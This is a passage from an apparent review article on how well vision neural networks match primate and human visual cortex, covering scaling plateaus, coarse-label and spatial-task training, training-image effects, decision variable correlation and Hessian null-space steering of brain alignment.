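$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

The table gives both noise-corrected scores at three levels of compute.

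| $C$ | Operations in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.07 to neural alignment, and the next adds only 0.03. Behavioural alignment gains 0.19 and then 0.15, so it is still rising steadily when neural alignment has almost stopped. (It means little that behavioural alignment overtakes neural alignment in the table, because the two scores measure different things.)

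The exponents imply that the distance between neural alignment and its plateau halves each time compute grows by a factor of $2^{1/0.16}$, or about 76. For behavioural alignment the factor is $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000. Neural alignment therefore approaches its limit much faster, but that limit is low. The curve for behavioural alignment has a limit of 1 but would reach 0.9 only at about $10^{32}$ operations, so no realistic training run could test the prediction that scale leads to perfect behavioural alignment.

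The last row of the table probably lies beyond the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained. Their largest network was a vision transformer with 304 million weights. Based on the compute per image that Gokce and colleagues list for it, training it for 100 epochs on ImageNet would take very roughly $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which makes $C$ about $5 \times 10^6$. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

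They did, however, check 94 networks that other groups had trained, some on much larger and more varied image datasets. These included CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Extensive training improved behavioural alignment, but neural alignment still levelled off. The same was true of ResNets trained with SimCLR instead of labels.

More data improved alignment more than larger networks did. In Gokce and Schrimpf's fitted curves, alignment leveled off at 0.44 when only network size increased, and at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet when the amount of data increased. They estimate that the best way to use ten times more compute would be to train a network twice as large on about five times more data.

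When Gokce and Schrimpf plotted both scores against accuracy, behavioural alignment rose closely with accuracy, while neural alignment rose at first and then flattened. Part of this difference may come from how they measured behaviour. Primates recognise most objects correctly, so a network that can barely tell objects apart can't match their pattern of errors and can't get a high behavioural score. Untrained ResNets, by contrast, already had fairly high neural alignment.

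### Which brain areas gain most

Scaling up networks improves their alignment with some brain areas more than others. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a separate curve for each area and found that the gain was smallest for V1, increased through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. Alignment with V1 and V2 improved little with more compute. Small networks trained on few images matched the higher areas poorly, so they had much more room to improve there.

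This order is not conclusive by itself, because the V1 and V2 recordings are responses to textures, while the V4 and IT recordings are responses to objects. Training on photographs of objects could improve alignment more for images of objects, whichever brain area was recorded.

Later results make this less worrying. Gokce and colleagues correlated the accuracy of supervised networks with their alignment in each brain area, using three sets of macaque recordings. In one set, electrodes recorded from V1, V4 and IT in the same monkeys as they viewed the same THINGS pictures. The table shows the correlations for networks trained on ImageNet.

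| Images the monkeys viewed | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Objects on random backgrounds | – | – | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| THINGS pictures | 0.62 | – | 0.78 | 0.82 |

With the THINGS pictures, the correlation between accuracy and brain alignment still increases from V1 to V4 to IT, so the kind of image can't fully explain this order. It probably does matter, because V1 alignment correlates much more strongly with accuracy for THINGS pictures than for textures. Networks trained on EcoSet showed the same order across the three areas.

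These results fit the weak version of the assumption that skill produces alignment, in which skill at a task improves alignment only in brain areas involved in that task. They also fit the finding that untrained networks already score high in V1, so training has little to add there.

### The relation among the most accurate networks

Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets of macaque recordings and human fMRI, EEG and MEG. In every dataset, alignment rose with compute, data and network size and then levelled off, at a height that varied between datasets. They fitted curves to the more than 600 controlled networks, then tested the curves' predictions on 12 larger networks from elsewhere, some trained on over 2 billion images. The larger networks followed the predicted curves. This is much better evidence for the plateau than the shape of a fitted curve, because the new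 networks lay far beyond the range of the original data.

Even so, more accurate networks still tended to have higher alignment. Accuracy and alignment were positively correlated in all 84 combinations of dataset and brain region, both for networks trained on ImageNet and for those trained on EcoSet. Many of these networks had learned from very few images, though, and a group of inaccurate networks with low alignment can produce a high correlation by itself. Gokce and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only networks with at least 40% accuracy, and averaged alignment over all eight datasets. The correlation was still 0.67 for the 142 ImageNet networks and 0.72 for the 124 EcoSet networks.

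A correlation this strong is compatible with the plateau because it measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not how steeply. If alignment rose only from 0.50 to 0.53 as accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, and every network fell close to that line, the correlation would still be nearly 1. The actual slope among accurate networks was shallow. In a comparison of two individual networks, a small vision transformer had an average alignment of 0.529, and a version with more than ten times as many weights had 0.539.

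Shen and colleagues found a weaker relation in a more varied collection of 594 published vision networks, which they compared with human fMRI, again using CKA. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with alignment at 0.53. A logarithmic curve fit the relation best, so the gains in alignment shrank as accuracy increased. Accuracy on harder versions of ImageNet gave similar correlations, between 0.46 and 0.53.

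A correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in alignment between these networks, so two equally accurate networks can differ a lot in alignment. Transformers scored slightly higher than convolutional networks of the same accuracy. The p-value (below $10^{-43}$) overstates the evidence, because many of the 594 networks share an architecture or a training method and so are not independent tests.

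It is surprising that Shen and colleagues found a positive relation where Linsley and colleagues found a trade-off, because both groups took their networks from the same public library, TIMM. Their methods differed in several ways, however:

| | Linsley and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Neurons in macaque IT | Human fMRI, averaged over the nine best-matching regions |
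| Images | 14 per monkey, divided into patches | Thousands of everyday scenes |
| Measure | Fitted regression | CKA, with no fitting |
| Layer | The best one for each network | A fixed depth, about three quarters of the way through |

Any of these choices could reverse the relation. A fixed depth may suit some networks better than others, and 14 images may happen to favour particular features. Scoring the same 135 networks on both sets of brain data, with both measures, would show which choice is responsible.

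The results from Gokce and colleagues are easier to reconcile with a trade-off in IT. Their networks with at least 40% accuracy span a wide range, whereas most published ImageNet networks are probably above 70%, where Schrimpf and colleagues saw the correlation weaken. Alignment could rise between 40% and 70% accuracy and then fall slightly, and the overall correlation would still be positive. Their analysis of accurate networks also averages over many brain regions, so it could hide a decline in IT. On the current evidence, gains in accuracy improve alignment much less near the top of the range than near the bottom. Whether alignment in IT actually falls depends on which networks, recordings and measures researchers choose.

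### What causes the plateau

Noise in the brain recordings can't explain why neural alignment levels off at about 0.48, because the score is already corrected for it. (The 0.48 is a correlation and should not be confused with the 48.5% of explainable variance that Yamins and colleagues reported. Squaring a correlation of 0.48 gives only about 23% of the variance.)

The amount of data available for fitting the regression is a better candidate. A few images aren't enough to determine which of a layer's finer features matter, so the regression may miss some that would predict brain activity well. For V1 and V2, Gokce and Schrimpf had only about 280 images for fitting.

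Gokce and colleagues measured this effect by fitting the mapping with different numbers of images. In every dataset the score rose in a roughly log-linear way, which means that each tenfold increase in images added about the same amount. Of all the changes they studied, this one had the largest effect on alignment. They also fitted curves to estimate where the scores would level off with unlimited images:

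| Dataset | Score with all available images | Estimated plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque recordings, THINGS pictures | 0.80 | Above 0.9 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.69 | About 0.8 |
| fMRI, THINGS | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| MEG, THINGS | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| EEG, THINGS (two datasets) | 0.25 and 0.45 | 1.0 |

The estimates of 1.0 are unreliable because when a score is still climbing in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the data contain almost no information about where it will stop. For one of the EEG datasets, the exponent of the curve was about 0.05. With that exponent, halving the distance to the plateau would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many images, and the dataset already has more than 22,000. The estimates for the macaque recordings and the Natural Scenes Dataset are more believable because those curves have begun to flatten.

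The score also depends on the form of the mapping. Gokce and colleagues tried a mapping that first learns which parts of the image to use, with this step shared across all the people or monkeys in a dataset. It raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 in the macaque recordings and from 0.69 to 0.72 in the Natural Scenes Dataset, but lowered it for MEG and one of the EEG datasets. So a plain linear regression misses some of what the networks contain, at least where the recordings are good.

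This evidence shows that better measurement would raise the plateau, but not that poor measurement causes the flattening. Every network is scored with the same limited number of images, and the regression still separates poor networks from good ones. The shortage of images would produce the plateau only if it lowered the best networks' scores more than the others', for instance because their extra features are subtle and need more images to detect. Researchers could test this by redrawing the compute curves with different amounts of mapping data. If the curves flattened later with more images, the plateau would be at least partly an artefact.

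Some evidence already suggests that the pattern is not purely an artefact. Gokce and colleagues repeated their analysis with RSA and CKA, which in their standard form need no mapping data. Alignment changed less with scale on these measures, but it still generally rose and then levelled off. The check is not fully independent, because they used the layers that had scored best with regression.

The best networks may also differ in ways that an average score doesn't capture. Höfling and colleagues point out that very different models often get similar scores, so it's unclear whether the measures can tell more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) divides a brain area's responses into separate dimensions that recur reliably, and measures how well a network predicts each one instead of giving the whole area one score. In some cases, a trained and an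 untrained network had similar overall scores but predicted different dimensions. A flat average could therefore hide a real change if networks get better at predicting some parts of the response and worse at others.

Gokce and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole datasets. A ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its images did best on the macaque and EEG recordings, while Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text, did best on fMRI and MEG. The two models' average scores were close.

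Still, some of the plateau probably reflects a real difference between networks and brains. Linsley and colleagues compared their maps of IT activity with the networks' predictions and found that very accurate networks often relied on the background of an image, while the neurons responded to faces and objects. They also trained six networks to classify ImageNet while attending to the parts of images that people find informative. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others, without losing accuracy. The neurons and the kind of regression were the same, so measurement was not what limited the ordinary networks. Gokce and colleagues also raised alignment a little by fine-tuning networks on neural data, which suggests that ordinary training leaves room for improvement.

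### Why finished networks can't show what happens during training

The relation between accuracy and brain alignment across finished networks need not hold within any one network as it trains, so we can't assume that the weak networks in these curves represent early training and the strong ones late training. The following invented example has three networks, each scored after one epoch and at the end of training.

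| Network | Accuracy after 1 epoch | Alignment after 1 epoch | Final accuracy | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| B | 30% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.45 |
| C | 40% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 |

Among the finished networks, accuracy and alignment correlate perfectly. Yet within each network, alignment does not change after the first epoch, while accuracy rises by 40 points. The correlation could come from the architecture, if C's design helps it both to recognise objects and to match the brain. Conversely, a group of finished networks could all have the same alignment even if each gained most of it late in training.

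The controlled networks are a better guide than a collection of published ones, because researchers can compare networks with the same architecture. But even among these, a finished network with little training differs from an early checkpoint. For example, Gokce and Schrimpf trained a network for 100 epochs on ten ImageNet images per category. It processed 10,000 images 100 times each, or a million in all, which takes nearly as much computation as one epoch of the full dataset. But it may have largely memorised those images, whereas a checkpoint after one epoch of the full dataset has processed over a million different photographs once each.

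The two are also at different stages of the training procedure. Gokce and Schrimpf raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, during the first five epochs and then lowered it gradually until the end. The changes are still getting larger after one epoch on the full dataset, but after 100 epochs on the small one they are tiny and the weights have settled. Networks trained with the same compute can therefore have quite different features, and possibly quite different alignment scores. For this reason, the scaling curves can't replace Gokce and Schrimpf's separate training curves for some of these architectures, which are direct evidence about timing.

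## Changing the training task

Changing what a network has to learn is a more direct test of whether learning to recognise objects makes it brain-like. If the features that predict brain activity come from learning to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, networks trained on an easier task, or on one without categories, should predict that activity less well.

### Eight classes instead of 1,000

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner kept ImageNet's photographs but replaced its 1,000 labels with 2 to 64 broad ones.

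To create the broad labels, they passed about 1.26 million photographs through a network that had already finished training, such as CLIP or AlexNet. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which that network's responses vary most. In CLIP, the first direction separates natural things from manufactured ones. Splitting the photographs at the median of this direction gives two classes, splitting them at the median of the second direction as well gives four, and so on. After $n$ splits, photograph $i$ belongs to class

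$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\, b_{ij}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 if the photograph lies above the median on direction $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. With three splits, a photograph that lies above, below and above the medians belongs to class 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The eight classes from CLIP each contain between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs of very different things.

Mehta and Bonner then trained networks on these labels from random weights. Most had an architecture similar to AlexNet and trained for 20 epochs. They compared these with a network that had the same architecture and was trained on the same photographs with the same procedure, but using ImageNet's original labels. Each of those labels carries about ten bits of information, while a label with eight possible values carries at most three.

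Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in RSA similarity to macaque IT and to the high-level ventral stream of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer showed the same pattern in the human data. The researchers normalised each voxel within each scanning session, so the artefact that Leutenegger found in V1 is unlikely to explain the result.

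Coarse labels did slightly worse on the encoding scores, which Mehta and Bonner computed for the human data, than on RSA. Networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class encoding score, and those trained on 32 matched it. The difference between the two measures makes sense because training on broad classes separates broad groups of images, as high-level visual cortex separates animals from artefacts, and RSA is more sensitive than regression to how prominent such distinctions are. The small shortfall at eight classes suggests that finer labels add a few features that help predict brain activity.

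Classification accuracy followed a different pattern from alignment. Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, and for a given number of classes it varied widely with the network that had supplied the labels, while alignment was similar for all of these label sources. Raw accuracies are not directly comparable across different numbers of classes, because guessing is right 12.5% of the time with eight classes and 0.1% of the time with 1,000. Although the eight-class networks never had to tell a beagle from a Labrador, they matched the brain about as well as a network that did.

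Coarse labels had an even clearer advantage when Mehta and Bonner compared networks with human judgements of similarity. About 12,000 people had made these judgements by picking the odd one out of three pictures, 4.7 million times in all. The eight-class network agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did on 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object. It also did better than every published network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. This doesn't conflict with the finding that behavioural alignment rises with accuracy, because behavioural alignment is based on recognition errors, not judgements of similarity.

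### Which broad labels work

The choice of classes mattered more than their number. Mehta and Bonner compared several ways of making coarse labels, with these results for RSA in the human ventral stream:

| Source of the labels | Result compared with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| Responses of a trained network | Matches or exceeds it from about 8 classes |
| Three distinctions chosen by hand | Matches it with 8 classes |
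| WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns | Rises with the number of classes and exceeds it at 57 |
| Raw pixels | Stays below even the untrained network |

The handcrafted labels recorded whether an object is natural or manufactured, whether it fits in the hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. They matter because labels taken from CLIP could pass on some of what CLIP learned from its 400 million captioned images. A label with eight values can carry only three bits, but choosing which three may have required a great deal of knowledge. The handcrafted labels don't depend on CLIP, but they still rely on human knowledge of what the objects are.

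For the pixel labels, the researchers applied the same PCA procedure to small versions of the photographs, so the classes reflected colour and the layout of light and dark. A network can learn such classes without recognising anything. The low score of the network trained on them shows that learning an easy task on varied photographs is not enough to produce a high score.

The eight-class task may also be harder than its small number of labels suggests. To separate natural from manufactured things across a million photographs, a network has to treat a beetle, a cauliflower and a horse as alike, and a toy horse as different, which probably takes many features. One could test this by freezing the eight-class network and training a linear classifier to predict the 1,000 original categories from its features. If the classifier did well, training on coarse labels would have produced fine-grained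 features.

### Why it isn't just a simpler version of the same network

A network trained on 1,000 classes also represents the broad distinctions, along with much extra detail. The coarse network might therefore match the brain well only because it lacks that detail. If so, removing the detail from the 1,000-class network should make it match the brain equally well.

Mehta and Bonner tested this by keeping only the first $k$ principal components of a layer's responses. If $x_i$ is the layer's response to image $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average response and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the first $k$ directions, each of length 1, the reduced response is

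$$\hat{x}_i = \bar{x} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[(x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v_j\right] v_j$$

They applied this to the 1,000-class network and to one trained on 16 coarse classes, keeping $k = 1$ to $50$ components and computing the RSA score each time. The coarse network matched the human ventral stream better from $k = 3$ onwards. If it were just a simplified version of the 1,000-class network, the two would have scored about the same at small $k$, so training on coarse labels had organised the images differently.

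In this control, Mehta and Bonner scored both networks at the layer that had best matched the brain in the coarse network. This favours the coarse network, because the 1,000-class network might have done better at another layer. The choice could affect the size of the gap but is less likely to explain why the curves do not meet at small $k$. Repeating the test with each network's own best layer would resolve this.

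### Learning position and pose instead of category

Networks trained on coarse labels still learn categories. In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead trained convolutional networks to estimate where an object is and how it is turned. They generated the training images with a 3D graphics engine, which gave them the exact distance, position and rotation of every object. They also trained networks to name the object's category from the same kind of image.

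On Brain-Score, networks trained to estimate only a few spatial properties matched neural data about as well as networks trained on hundreds of categories. Networks that estimated spatial properties more accurately also tended to have higher neural alignment, even though the task wasn't recognition.

V4 and IT matter most in this comparison. Similar scores in V1 and V2 would be unsurprising, because training adds little to the scores there whatever the task. The evidence is least settled for IT, where results on further recordings that Brain-Score keeps private were mixed.

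Xie and colleagues also compared the networks with each other and found that spatial and category networks had very similar, though not identical, internal responses in their early and middle layers. Part of the reason seems to be that the training images varied in more ways than the task required. A network that learns to name chairs is trained on images of chairs at many positions and angles, and one that learns to estimate angles is trained on images of many kinds of object. Each network has to handle the variation that its task doesn't require it to report, and may end up representing it, so different tasks can produce similar internal responses.

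### Tasks that do make a difference

The training task still matters. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) compared 23 networks from Taskonomy, a project that trained one architecture on one set of about 4.5 million images for many different tasks. They used each network to predict how single neurons in macaque V1 and V4 responded to greyscale ImageNet photographs.

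In V4, the networks trained to classify scenes and objects scored highest, at 0.412 and 0.409. Networks trained to find edges or distinctive points in the flat image did no better than an untrained network. The task mattered much less in V1, where networks trained to estimate depth or divide up an image scored about as high as any other, at around 0.69.

These results conflict less with those of Xie and colleagues than they seem to. After the two classifiers, the networks that best predicted V4 were those that had learned about three-dimensional structure, such as the orientation of surfaces. Their improvement over an untrained network was 81% as large as the scene classifier's. Estimating an object's pose is a task of this kind, because the network has to separate the object from its background and work out its shape, neither of which is needed to find edges. Many kinds of task may therefore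 produce V4-like features, provided they can't be solved from local patterns alone.

More recent work suggests that training on different tasks also helps networks explain different parts of the variation in IT responses. *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals* (2025) tested networks trained to predict memorability (how likely people are to remember an image). These networks explained some of the variation that recognition networks did not. Ziaee (2026), in a thesis on the same question, found that networks trained on both memorability and recognition explained more of the variation. The improvement from adding a second task suggests that the two tasks produce somewhat different features.

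### The effect of the training images

Changing the training images can matter as much as changing the task. Gokce and Schrimpf trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 on several labelled image datasets and compared its brain alignment to the curves they had fitted to ImageNet and EcoSet.

| Collection | Images | Categories | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, cleaned | about 11 million | 10,450, mixed | Close to the curves |
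| Places365 | about 1.8 million | 365 kinds of scene | Below the curves |
| Infinite MNIST | 1.2 million | 10 handwritten digits | Hardly improves with training |

Training on handwritten digits failed because the images contain no texture, depth, lighting or background, so a network can learn to classify them almost perfectly without any of the features needed for natural scenes. A shortage of images can't explain the result, because the digit collection is nearly as large as ImageNet. The small number of categories can't explain it either, since Mehta and Bonner got high alignment from eight classes and about a million photographs, though they used different networks and brain data, so the comparison is only rough. The pixel labels failed because the task didn't require the network to make much use of the photographs, even though the photographs were rich enough.

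The shortfall for Places365 is harder to interpret because the dataset has both scene photographs and scene labels, and either could be the cause. Cadena and colleagues found that classifying scenes was as good a task as classifying objects when the images were the same, which suggests that the photographs caused the shortfall rather than the task. But Gokce and Schrimpf's comparison favours networks trained on pictures of objects, because their V4 and IT recordings are responses to objects and their overall score includes behavioural alignment. Raugel and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared everyday photographs with satellite and cell images.

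Two other comparisons also favour varied images of objects:

- Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found that training on ImageNet predicted neurons better than training on Places365, or on far larger collections from Instagram and from CLIP. CLIP also learns from captions, so that difference isn't due to images alone.
- *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far a network's features resemble those of other networks, rather than the brain. With the same architecture and self-supervised method, this score was 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 on scenes and 0.106 on ImageNet.

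The face collection was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a lack of images doesn't explain the low score from training on it. Höfling and colleagues found that the Taskonomy networks, which were trained only on indoor scenes, matched human visual cortex less well than every other model they tested. The group includes networks trained for many different tasks, so the narrow range of images is a likely reason for the poor match, although the networks they were compared with differed in other ways too.

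### What equal scores can mean

The coarse-label and spatial-task experiments show that a network can align with brain activity as well as one trained on fine-grained recognition, without that training. They leave open whether the networks match the brain in the same way. The different tasks may have produced the same features, or different features that the alignment scores can't distinguish.

The similarity between the networks of Xie and colleagues is evidence that they share features, at least in early and middle layers. But those features may not be the most important ones. *Representation Biases* points out that separate systems may agree mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, because those features tend to dominate their responses. Such a match would be real, but it would reveal little about how either system solves its task.

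There are also reasons to think that the scores are blunt, starting with simple arithmetic. Suppose two networks' dissimilarity tables both correlate at 0.3 with the brain's. The correlation between the two networks must then lie between

$$0.3^2 - (1 - 0.3^2) = -0.82 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3^2 + (1 - 0.3^2) = 1$$

which allows almost anything. If both correlated at 0.9 with the brain, they would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Equal scores are therefore strong evidence of similarity only when they are high, and uncorrected RSA scores rarely are. The 16-class and 1,000-class networks are a case in point, because they organise images differently even though both do well in the ventral stream.

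Encoding scores can also hide large differences. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet with the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams of the human visual system. The dorsal stream is important for guiding action, and the lateral stream lies between the other two. The paper compared a linear readout with a stricter measure, which breaks responses down into components that are each active for only a few images. Unlike a regression, the stricter measure doesn't allow features to be freely remixed.

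| Stream | Linear readout, untrained | Linear readout, trained | Stricter measure, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal | 0.091 to 0.120 | 0.232 | 0.058 |
| Lateral | 0.091 to 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.047 |
| Ventral | 0.091 to 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.187 |

A network trained to recognise objects resembles all three visual streams when compared using linear regression, and the dorsal stream most of all. Under the stricter measure, it clearly matches only the ventral stream. If regression can miss differences between whole streams, it could easily miss differences between a network trained on categories and one trained on poses.

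Höfling and colleagues developed another test, which compares a network with many brain regions at once. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant areas worse still. Each region has a characteristic profile, which is very consistent between people. A layer that resembles V1 should have V1's profile as well as a high score for V1. Models with equivalent scores often had different profiles, and none matched the brain's profiles as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest scores overall, did poorly on this test in most regions.

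Such scores can miss differences in how networks and the brain code position. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, used an illusion in which watching a pattern drift to the right makes a stationary object seem further left. People misplaced objects by about 0.2 degrees of visual angle after rightward motion, and the position a linear decoder read from macaque IT shifted in the same direction. ResNet-18 encoded horizontal position more accurately than the recorded IT sites (a correlation of 0.81 with the true position, against about 0.60), but neither standard image networks nor video networks showed the shift. A network can thus contain the same information as IT and score well on still images, yet represent an object's actual position rather than its perceived position.

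## Separating the features that predict the brain from those that solve the task

Training a network on a different task changes all of its features at once, so it can't show which features in a single network predict brain activity and which produce the network's answers. Several studies try to separate the two by examining trained networks.

The features that predict brain activity can differ from those that solve the task. Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs and cats. One of its features tracks the animal's shape, another tracks whether the background is busy or plain, and a neuron in the brain responds to both shape and background.

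| Photograph | Shape feature | Background feature | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, busy background | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Dog, plain background | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat, busy background | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat, plain background | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Each feature has a correlation of 0.71 with the neuron's response, and a regression on both predicts the response perfectly. But only the shape feature separates dogs from cats. Removing the background feature would lower the network's encoding score from 1 to 0.71 without changing any of its answers. A network with only the background feature would also score 0.71, but it would tell dogs from cats no better than chance.

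### Comparing decisions image by image

One solution is to compare only the parts of the responses that help to tell two categories apart. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) do this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. Their measure, DVC, builds on signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two options as depending on a single number, the decision variable. For example, an observer answers "car" if the number is above a threshold and "plane" otherwise. A typical car lies far above the threshold, while an odd-looking one lies close to it. DVC is the correlation between two observers' decision variables, so it is high if the same cars are clear-cut or borderline for both.

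The recordings come from the experiment behind Brain-Score's V4 and IT tests. Two macaques looked at 3,200 images of objects from eight categories, without making any choices. Qian and colleagues therefore worked out what the best linear decision based on each monkey's neurons would have been. For every pair of categories, they took these steps:

1. They reduced the responses of 100 V4 and IT neurons to 25 principal components.
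2. They found the direction in these components that best separates the two categories.
3. They read off each image's position along that direction, which is its decision variable.
4. They did the same for a network's penultimate layer, the last one before its output, and correlated the two sets of decision variables within each category.

Staying within a category matters because any two accurate observers give cars higher values than planes. Mixing the categories would produce a high correlation even if the observers disagreed about every individual car.

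To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each monkey's neurons, and each network's units, into two halves:

$$\text{DVC} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{\sqrt{r_A \, r_B}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between half of one observer and half of the other, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the correlations between the two halves of observer A and the two halves of observer B. With invented values of 0.2 for $r_{\text{cross}}$, 0.5 for the monkey's halves and 0.9 for the network's, the DVC would be 0.2/0.67, or about 0.30.

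| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or richer datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, agreement with the monkeys fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.70. The networks ranged from AlexNet, at 57% accuracy, to a recent EfficientNet at 85%. Qian and colleagues found the same trend in recordings from another monkey, where the correlation was −0.84.

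Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it, didn't raise agreement with the monkeys' decisions. It did make the networks' decisions agree with each other, at an average DVC of 0.69, so the networks seem to have converged on a different solution from the monkeys'. By contrast, an adversarially trained ResNet had the best encoding scores on the macaque recordings in Gokce and colleagues' study. A network's features can apparently predict neurons well even if its decisions aren't similar to the monkeys'.

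More training data didn't raise DVC either. The 13 networks in the last row had learned from sources such as a tenfold larger version of ImageNet, Instagram photographs with hashtags, or images with captions. Most were more accurate than the ordinary ImageNet networks, so their lower DVC fits the general trend.

The trend doesn't prove that better recognition makes a network less like the brain, because the more accurate networks also tend to be newer and to have different architectures, as in the study by Linsley and colleagues. Qian and colleagues also used the penultimate layer of every network, although the best match to IT is often in an earlier layer. If the last layers of newer networks are more specialised for ImageNet's labels, DVC could fall even when an earlier layer still matches IT well. Testing every layer would show whether this happened.

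Part of the agreement between networks and monkeys could come from simple cues in the images. Even the raw pixels had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other, because differences in outline separate some of the categories. If accurate networks discard more of these cues, their DVC would fall for a reason that has little to do with how they recognise objects.

Other measures show a different relation to accuracy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that alignment with human fMRI rises with performance, and Gokce and Schrimpf found the same for behavioural alignment, although measures based on errors partly reward accuracy itself. Qian and colleagues show how strong this effect can be for Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong. If their accuracies differ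 by $d$, kappa can't exceed

$$\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

When a monkey is 90% accurate, the limit is 0.45 for a network that is 60% accurate and 0.90 for one that is 85% accurate.

### Changing a network's features while keeping its answers

If the features that predict brain activity were the ones that solve the task, changing how well a network predicts brain activity should change its answers. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues tested this in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (September 2026) by adjusting the weights of trained networks in ways that hardly affect their outputs.

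A network with millions of weights usually has many such adjustments available. A change in one layer may cancel a change in another, or affect only features that contribute little to the answer. The method searches for these adjustments step by step:

1. Record the trained network's outputs for a fixed set of images.
2. Find combinations of small weight changes that leave those outputs almost unchanged. These are the flat directions, which together form the "null space" of the title.
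3. Among the flat directions, move the weights in the way that most improves the prediction of IT neurons, or most worsens it.
4. Correct any drift by briefly training the network to reproduce its original outputs.
5. Find the flat directions again from the new position, and repeat.

The second step relies on the curvature of a simple error measure. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights, the error is half the average squared change in output:

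$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

This error is zero at the start, and a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises it to about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the error rises in each direction. Moving the weights in a direction with a large eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the outputs quickly, while moving them in a flat direction, where the eigenvalue is near zero, barely changes the outputs. When steering towards a higher or lower IT score, the method multiplies the movement in each direction by $1/(1+\lambda/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets how small an eigenvalue must be to count as flat. A perfectly flat direction keeps all of its movement, and one with $\lambda = 100\mu$ keeps about 1%.

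Huang and colleagues applied the method to two vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet images: the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, with 86 million weights, and ViT-S, with 22 million. They measured the effect with Brain-Score's official encoding score for IT.

| Network | Steered down | Steered up | Difference | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard leader | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 | Images and sites used for steering |
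| Leaderboard leader | – | – | 0.039 | New images and new sites |
| ViT-S | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 | New images |

For comparison, the scores of seven different architectures spanned 0.074, so steering a single network could shift its IT score by about as much as switching to another architecture. In the strictest test, which used both new images and new recording sites, the shift was only about half the spread between architectures. Some of the larger shift therefore came from tailoring the network to particular images and neurons.

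Steering also changed the networks' answers slightly. Each steered network's top answer stayed the same on at least 94% of images, and the probabilities it gave to the categories barely changed. Huang and colleagues don't say which images they used for this check.

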